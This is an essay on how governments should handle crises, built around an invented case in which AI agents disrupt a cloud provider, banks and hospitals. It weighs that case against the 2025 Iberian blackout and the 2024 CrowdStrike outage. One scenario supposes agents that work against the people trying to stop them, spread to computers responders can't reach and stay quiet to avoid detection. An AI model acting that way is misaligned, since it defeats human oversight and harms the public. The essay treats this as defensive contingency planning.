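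Investigations need a permanent body because setting up a new one takes too long. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report more than four years after the first lockdown. Air accident investigators, who already have staff and powers, normally issue preliminary facts within 30 days. A legislative committee can question ministers even sooner, and can monitor whether they respect the limits on their emergency powers.

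Citizens' panels are most useful before a crisis or during a slow breakdown. Officials choosing between reconnecting a port and reconnecting benefit payments could point to a ranking that ordinary people had made in calm conditions. They could depart from that ranking, but they would have to explain why.

### What to disclose and when

The case for openness is partly practical. People can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and a government caught lying will find its next instruction harder to enforce. According to *Trust as a catalyst*, low trust pushes governments towards compulsory measures, which are more complicated and expensive.

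Officials should still delay publishing some details. For example, publishing the software flaw that an AI system is exploiting would help other attackers until engineers have fixed it. Officials can tell people which devices to disconnect without describing the flaw. They should also say that they are withholding something, let the independent investigator see it, and set a date for publishing it or explaining why they still can't.

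Bank rescues are harder, because even admitting that a secret exists could start a run. In autumn 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent about £60 billion to two large banks, RBS and HBOS, and disclosed it only in November 2009. The secrecy probably protected depositors by helping to prevent a run, but partly at the expense of Lloyds shareholders, who had voted to buy HBOS without knowing about the loans. Thousands of them later sued, unsuccessfully.

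An emergency loan to a bank is also hard to keep secret. If 40 people know about it for five days, and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of letting it slip, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. News of Northern Rock's loan came out before the government had arranged a full guarantee. Officials should have the money, the guarantee and the announcement ready before they tell that many people, and release all three at once if the news leaks. In the meantime, they can decline to discuss an individual bank, but they shouldn't say it is fine when it isn't.

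## Which decisions matter most in the first hours, days and weeks

In a joint breakdown, ministers might face many decisions on the same afternoon, including whether to announce a bank rescue. Portugal's government had to make several decisions at once on 28 April 2025, when the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost electricity. According to a parliamentary working group cited in *It felt like the world was ending* (Dos Santos Cardoso and Palma, 2026), the government relied on "intuition" in the first minutes and had no established plan. Ministers who rely on intuition tend to deal first with whatever looks most alarming, when another decision may matter more.

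### A test for ranking decisions

Officials can ask three questions about each decision:

- How soon does the chance to act close?
- How many other decisions depend on it?
- Can they reverse it?

The time available also determines who should decide. The Iberian grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Spain had equipment that could have lowered the rising voltage, but operators had to connect it by hand. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, only about 58 per cent of that equipment's capacity was connected just before the collapse, and there was no time to connect the rest. When there are only seconds to act, the action has to be automatic; when there are minutes, the operator on duty should decide, and ministers should get only the decisions that can wait for them.

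Automatic measures also have to suit the failure. The grids' automatic defences worked as designed, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, whereas excess voltage caused this collapse.

After a power failure, a government may lose the chance to reach many people by phone without noticing, while it is still perfecting its statement. Batteries at Portugal's mobile phone masts last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* found that disruption to Portugal's mobile networks peaked six to eight hours after the power failed.

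A decision is reversible only if undoing it also undoes its effects, so reversibility is easy to overestimate. On 19 July 2024, the computer security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines, about 8.5 million of them according to Breach Craft's *Reflections on the CrowdStrike Outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time.

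Officials should start with decisions that can't wait and that many other decisions depend on. If one of these is hard to reverse, they should look for a smaller, reversible version they can carry out immediately.

### When waiting pays

Waiting for another hour makes sense only if

expected gain from the information that arrives in that hour > expected damage during that hour

The gain from waiting for better information is how much that information lowers the expected harm from a wrong choice. If the information couldn't change the choice, there is no gain. The damage from waiting includes lost opportunities, such as the chance to contain an AI system before it spreads to computers that responders can't reach.

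ENTSO-E published the full causes of the Iberian blackout nearly 11 months after it happened. Euronews' *Power returns after massive blackout in Spain and Portugal as fallout continues* (2025) reported that several early theories, including a cyberattack, had been discounted by the next day. It is often worth waiting briefly to learn whether an attacker is still active, because that can change the response, but it is rarely worth waiting for a complete explanation.

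For AI agents, that explanation might come even later. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that when the parts of a complex system are tightly connected, people may struggle to understand an error, let alone respond to it. But too little information can also lead to overreaction. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise told Smith and colleagues that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive, even disruptive, measures.

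### An invented case

The following case is invented, including all its numbers. At 8 am on a Monday, AI agents belonging to a software company appear to be changing settings at a cloud provider, and 12 of the provider's 40 data centres are affected. By 9 am, card payments have failed at three banks and several hospitals have lost access to patient records. Shares fall 7 per cent soon after the market opens, which triggers the first trading halt. The government blames AI agents, but many people think this is a cover story for seizing their savings, and queues form at cash machines.

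The crisis team meets at 10 am and considers three explanations:

- Accident (50 per cent likely): the agents are malfunctioning and setting each other off.
- Attack (20 per cent): the agents are working against the people trying to stop them.
- False alarm (30 per cent): the agents are doing routine maintenance, and a faulty software update like CrowdStrike's has caused the failures.

The table applies the ranking test to six decisions.

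| Decision | When the chance closes | What depends on it | Reversible? | When to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one lead | Before agencies give conflicting orders | Every other decision | Yes | Now |
| Disconnect the 12 data centres | Before the agents spread, perhaps by 11 am | Repairs, the wider shutdown, public messages | Mostly, within hours | Now |
| Save the logs | Before anyone restarts the machines | Finding the cause, restarting safely | Lost logs are gone for good | Now |
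| Close the stock market for the day | Before the next large fall | Little outside finance | Yes, the next morning | By noon |
| Disconnect the other 28 data centres | Unclear until engineers scan them | Payments and hospitals nationwide | Only partly, since patients could die | After a scan |
| Ban the provider from public contracts | Not for months | Little | Slowly and at great cost | After an investigation |

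Saving the logs might seem like a job for later, but it ranks above closing the stock market because nobody can recreate them.

### The first hours

The team should allow perhaps 30 minutes to confirm the incident. Two sources are enough if they don't share a monitoring tool, such as the cloud provider's own logs and a bank's record of failed connections. The team can take reversible steps that cause little disruption before it is certain.

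Naming a lead helps only if other people can reach that person. During the blackout, Portugal's government lacked the equipment for all its members to communicate immediately over the emergency radio network, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026). The government has since provided terminals.

The lead should order the 12 data centres to disconnect from the network but keep their power on. Switching a computer off erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of what the agents were doing. Agents could still cause damage inside a disconnected site, so engineers need to watch each site and be ready to cut its power.

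Protecting payments mostly means helping shops keep taking them. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) found that the central payment systems mostly kept working during the blackout. Card payments still fell by about 55 per cent, because many shops had closed or had lost power or their connection. Large shops with generators and offline card approval did best. At small shops, payments fell by more than 80 per cent at the worst moments. Fewer than 4 per cent of cash machines had backup power.

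Some backups also failed at the same time as the systems they were meant to replace. Late that afternoon, both the main and alternative communications providers for Spain's instant payments had problems. The crisis team should ask whether each backup uses the same cables, supplier or data centre as the original. Several routes do help if they are separate. Portugal's emergency number was hard to reach from fixed phones but still worked wherever at least one mobile network did, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025).

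Someone needs to check how much fuel hospitals have. Portugal's working group wants hospitals to have enough energy for 72 hours and proposes raising the limit on fuel storage at such sites from 500 to 3,000 litres. If a generator burns 40 litres an hour, 500 litres last 12.5 hours and 3,000 litres last 75. With only 500 litres, a hospital with that generator would miss the 72-hour target unless it got more fuel in time.

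#### Should the shutdown stop benefit payments?

One of the 12 data centres sends the country's benefit payments. If the crisis team disconnects it now, 400,000 people will be paid two days late. The team could instead keep it connected until noon to send the payments. The table shows the total cost of each choice, including hardship.

| | Accident | Attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect now | £30 million | £30 million | £30 million |
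| Keep connected until noon | £5 million | £500 million | £0 |

Keeping the site connected is cheaper in two of the three cases, and it avoids giving people who already distrust the government an empty account to point to. But an attack could use the connection to spread. Using the team's probabilities, waiting until noon costs

0.50 × £5 million + 0.20 × £500 million + 0.30 × £0 = £102.5 million

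on average, compared with £30 million for disconnecting now. The team should therefore disconnect. If the chance of a false alarm stays at 30 per cent, keeping the site connected becomes cheaper only when the chance of an attack is below about 5 per cent.

The government can reduce hardship by using an offline copy of the payment records to repeat last month's payments through a bank that still works. Some people will get the wrong amount, but officials can correct that later.

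Disconnecting the 12 sites also provides evidence about the cause. If the agents were only setting each other off, activity elsewhere should die down. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an attack would move to new sites, a 5 per cent chance that an accident would, and no chance that a false alarm would. If activity moves, the probability of an attack rises from 20 to about 83 per cent. If it does not, the probability falls to about 9 per cent, which is still too high to reconnect the benefits site. A capable attacker might deliberately stay quiet, which would make the lack of activity even less reassuring.

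### The first days

By Monday evening, the main question is whether to disconnect the other 28 data centres. The team thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the agents are running in them. If they are, leaving the sites connected will cause £1 billion of damage. Disconnecting the sites would prevent that damage but cost £350 million in lost services.

Leaving the sites connected costs £300 million on average (0.30 × £1 billion), so without more information it is slightly better than disconnecting them. A reliable scan would let the team disconnect the sites only if it found agents, which would cost £105 million on average (0.30 × £350 million). The scan is therefore worth

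£300 million − £105 million = £195 million

If waiting for the scan result causes £10 million of damage an hour, waiting is worthwhile for up to about 19 hours. At £50 million an hour, the limit is less than four hours. If the scan misses one in five infections, its value falls to £156 million and the limit at £10 million an hour falls to about 15 hours. Disconnecting the 12 sites on Monday morning made waiting possible by reducing the damage that builds up in the meantime.

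The scan can also narrow the shutdown. If it shows that four of the 12 disconnected sites are clean, engineers can reconnect those, starting with any that serve hospitals.

The government should tell other governments about the incident on the first day, before anyone knows whether their help is necessary. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reports that the country's links with its neighbours were crucial to restoring power in 2025. Several regions failed to restart their own power and had to draw it from neighbouring areas. In the invented case, other countries could search their own data centres for the same agents. The message should describe what has happened without accusing anyone, because an accusation would be hard to withdraw if the cause turned out to be a software update.

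A government can start income support with small measures, such as extending deadlines, in addition to the relief schemes it has prepared. La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, announced that it was extending administrative deadlines to 6 May for people affected by the blackout. Such an extension costs little and expires automatically.

#### Should the stock market reopen?

The finance ministry has to decide on Monday night whether to reopen the stock market on Tuesday or keep it closed until Thursday, when engineers expect to know more.

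A longer closure prevents trading while three banks are partly offline and rumours are driving prices. American exchanges closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because of damaged communications. Shares still fell about 7 per cent on the day trading resumed, so a closure doesn't remove the losses people expect. In the invented case, a longer closure would also seem to confirm the rumour that the government is trapping people's money.

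Reopening on Tuesday would help counter the rumour. But if some brokers can't connect, their customers would watch prices fall without being able to sell, and would have good reason to feel cheated.

If nearly all brokers can trade, reopening on Tuesday is better, with the normal trading halts in place. Otherwise the ministry should announce a fixed reopening time and concentrate on giving people access to their bank deposits, which matter more to most households than shares do.

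That requires cash, even where nothing has failed. BBVA Research's *El apagón en tiempo real* (2025) found that the bank's customers in Spanish provinces unaffected by the blackout withdrew 67 per cent more cash that day than on comparable days. Cremades and colleagues found that withdrawals across Spain more than doubled the next day. The central bank should therefore send extra notes to unaffected regions on Monday afternoon.

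### The first weeks

#### The order of restoration

Officials naturally want to restore the most important services first. Portugal's grid operator gave priority to hospitals, water supply and transport, according to Enlit. But important services often depend on something few people have heard of.

Many of the machines that crashed in July 2024 used BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts a computer's disk. Staff often needed a separate recovery key for each machine before they could repair it. The CyberWire's *Understanding the CrowdStrike-induced Microsoft outage* points out that recovery would be harder if the keys were stored on systems that had also crashed. CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Active Directory* (2024) warns that anyone who had lost a key had limited options. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes a workaround that required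 several manual steps.

Suppose a hospital's patient records depend on a log-in server, the server needs a recovery key, and staff can fetch the key only over the network. Restoring the network takes one hour, finding the key takes three, restarting the server takes two and restoring the records takes four, so recovery takes 10 hours. Keeping a printed copy of the key in a safe would save three hours and cost almost nothing, while doubling the number of engineers working on the records might save two.

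The electricity grid also depended on backup power and voice communications. Nuclear plants needed electricity themselves after the blackout, and several ran on emergency diesel generators until late in the evening, according to Catalan News' *Civil Protection Service says electrical power returns to 63% of Catalonia* (2025). The Spanish prime minister said the four nuclear facilities online that day did not help restore the grid (Fortune, 2025). Voice communications failed at local network operators and power stations, which slowed the restoration. The expert panel now recommends at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't rely on public networks.

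A service can stay down after its machines restart. In many parts of Spain, communications took two hours to return after the power came back. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the CrowdStrike outage, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not process the backlog of changes. Officials should therefore measure recovery by completed payments and treated patients rather than by repaired computers.

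Gruetzemacher names governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as the priorities for recovery but doesn't put them in order. For the invented case, a reasonable order would be:

1. emergency communications, recovery keys and log-in servers;
2. hospitals, emergency calls, power and water;
3. deliveries of food, medicine and fuel;
4. online card payments and benefits, which have temporary substitutes;
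5. other businesses;
6. the AI agents, in a restricted mode and only after an independent check.

Reconnecting everything at once is risky. In the blackout, reconnecting lines with a lot of solar power too early could collapse the small areas that engineers had just restarted. Engineers could reconnect one of the 12 data centres first, watch it for six hours, and then add two, four and five more. A problem with the first site would then affect only that site. The whole process would take 24 hours, including six hours of checks after the last group.

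#### Should repairs wait for the investigation?

Engineers could wipe and rebuild all 12 data centres by Friday, or rebuild 10 and seal the other two for three weeks as evidence.

Rebuilding all 12 would restore payments and hospital systems sooner, but sealing two would preserve evidence for an investigation. People who suspect a cover-up won't easily accept the findings if the government has destroyed much of the evidence. Investigators of the Iberian blackout had trouble collecting data, according to Lusa's *Experts emphasise lack of data, no blame attributed in blackout report* (2025). The expert panel now wants grid companies to practise delivering standardised data within 24 hours of a major event.

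If each site has an independent 50 per cent chance of holding the crucial evidence, sealing two gives a 75 per cent chance of preserving it, and sealing four gives a 94 per cent chance. Sealing two sites that no hospital uses seems a reasonable compromise. If the repairs are urgent, an independent investigator could copy the disks first, although the copies would not include everything in the machines' working memory.

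#### What to end and what to leave alone

The government should end emergency powers one at a time. It should also avoid permanent changes until investigators understand what happened. During the CrowdStrike outage, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors threats to computer networks, advised customers not to "rip out" the company's software before carefully evaluating the alternatives. Banning the cloud provider in the first week could similarly push hospitals onto an unfamiliar system that fails in a different way.

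Gruetzemacher adds that a recovery is inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power or limits future options. In the invented case, moving all public services to the one cloud provider that stayed online might appeal to officials because it would be quick, but the next incident could then stop every service at once.

### How the cause changes the choice

The best choice for several decisions depends on which of the three explanations is true, so a crisis team that treats the first explanation as settled may continue with the wrong response for days.

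| Decision | Accident | Attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 disconnected sites | Disable what lets the agents set each other off, then reconnect | Rebuild from clean copies before reconnecting | Reconnect at once and install the repair |
| The other 28 sites | Leave connected and limit what agents can do | Disconnect if the scan finds agents | Leave connected |
| Other governments | Warn those that use the same agents | Share technical records and ask them to search | Correct the first message the same day |
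| Public explanation | Name the fault and the operator | Say what is known, but withhold details that help attackers | Admit the mistake and explain the real cause |
| Emergency powers | End them as services return | Renew only with new evidence | End them immediately |

If an alarm about AI is false but the outage is real, disconnecting the sites would make the outage worse, because a disconnected machine can't download the repair. The same cause might also affect unconnected organisations. An analyst quoted in InformationWeek's *CrowdStrike Aftermath* attributes the size of the 2024 outage to the popularity of both Windows and CrowdStrike. The SANS Internet Storm Center explained that customers could delay updates to the security software itself, but not to the kind of file that caused the crash. The crisis team should therefore ask early what the failing machines have in common, including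 recent updates.

If the team can't yet tell an accident from an attack, it should prepare for an attack where a mistake would be permanent and assume an accident where it can easily reverse its decision. The 12 sites therefore stay offline until somebody has checked them, while shops, deliveries and the other 28 sites keep running.

### A one-page playbook

The times below are for the invented case and are counted from the 8 am alarm. A government would need to replace them with times from its own tests.

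| Decision | Owner | Information needed | Latest useful time | Condition for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one lead | Head of government | Who is available and reachable | 10.15 am Monday | The lead is unreachable or has a conflict of interest |
| Confirm the incident | Named technical official | Two sources that don't share a tool | 10.30 am Monday | Another cause explains the failures |
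| Disconnect the 12 sites | Minister, on technical advice | Affected sites and the hospitals that use them | 11 am Monday | An independent check finds no remaining threat |
| Save the logs | Cloud provider, with an investigator present | Where the logs are and when machines overwrite them | Before any restart | None until the investigation and court cases end |
| Switch to offline payments and hospital backups | Central bank and health ministry | Hours of fuel, and shops that can take cards offline | Noon Monday | Online services work for 24 hours |
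| Tell the public | Named spokesperson | What officials know, and the time of the next update | 10.30 am Monday, or within two hours of a power cut | New facts contradict the message |
| Contact other governments | Foreign ministry, with engineers | Which systems are affected and where | Monday evening | The alarm proves false |
| Disconnect the other 28 sites | Minister, on technical advice | Scan results and the hourly cost of waiting | When waiting costs more than the scan is worth, at most 19 hours after it starts | The scan finds no agents |
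| Reopen the stock market | Finance ministry and market regulator | Share of brokers that can trade | Monday night, for Tuesday's opening | Many brokers lose their connection |
| Start income support | Finance ministry | Who has missed a payment | Tuesday morning | Normal payments resume |
| Reconnect services | Lead, after a check by people who did not make the repairs | List of what each service depends on | Before hospital fuel or medicine runs out | The agents reappear |
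| End emergency powers | Ministers, with a vote for any extension | Which powers are still necessary | The expiry date of each power | New evidence and a new vote |
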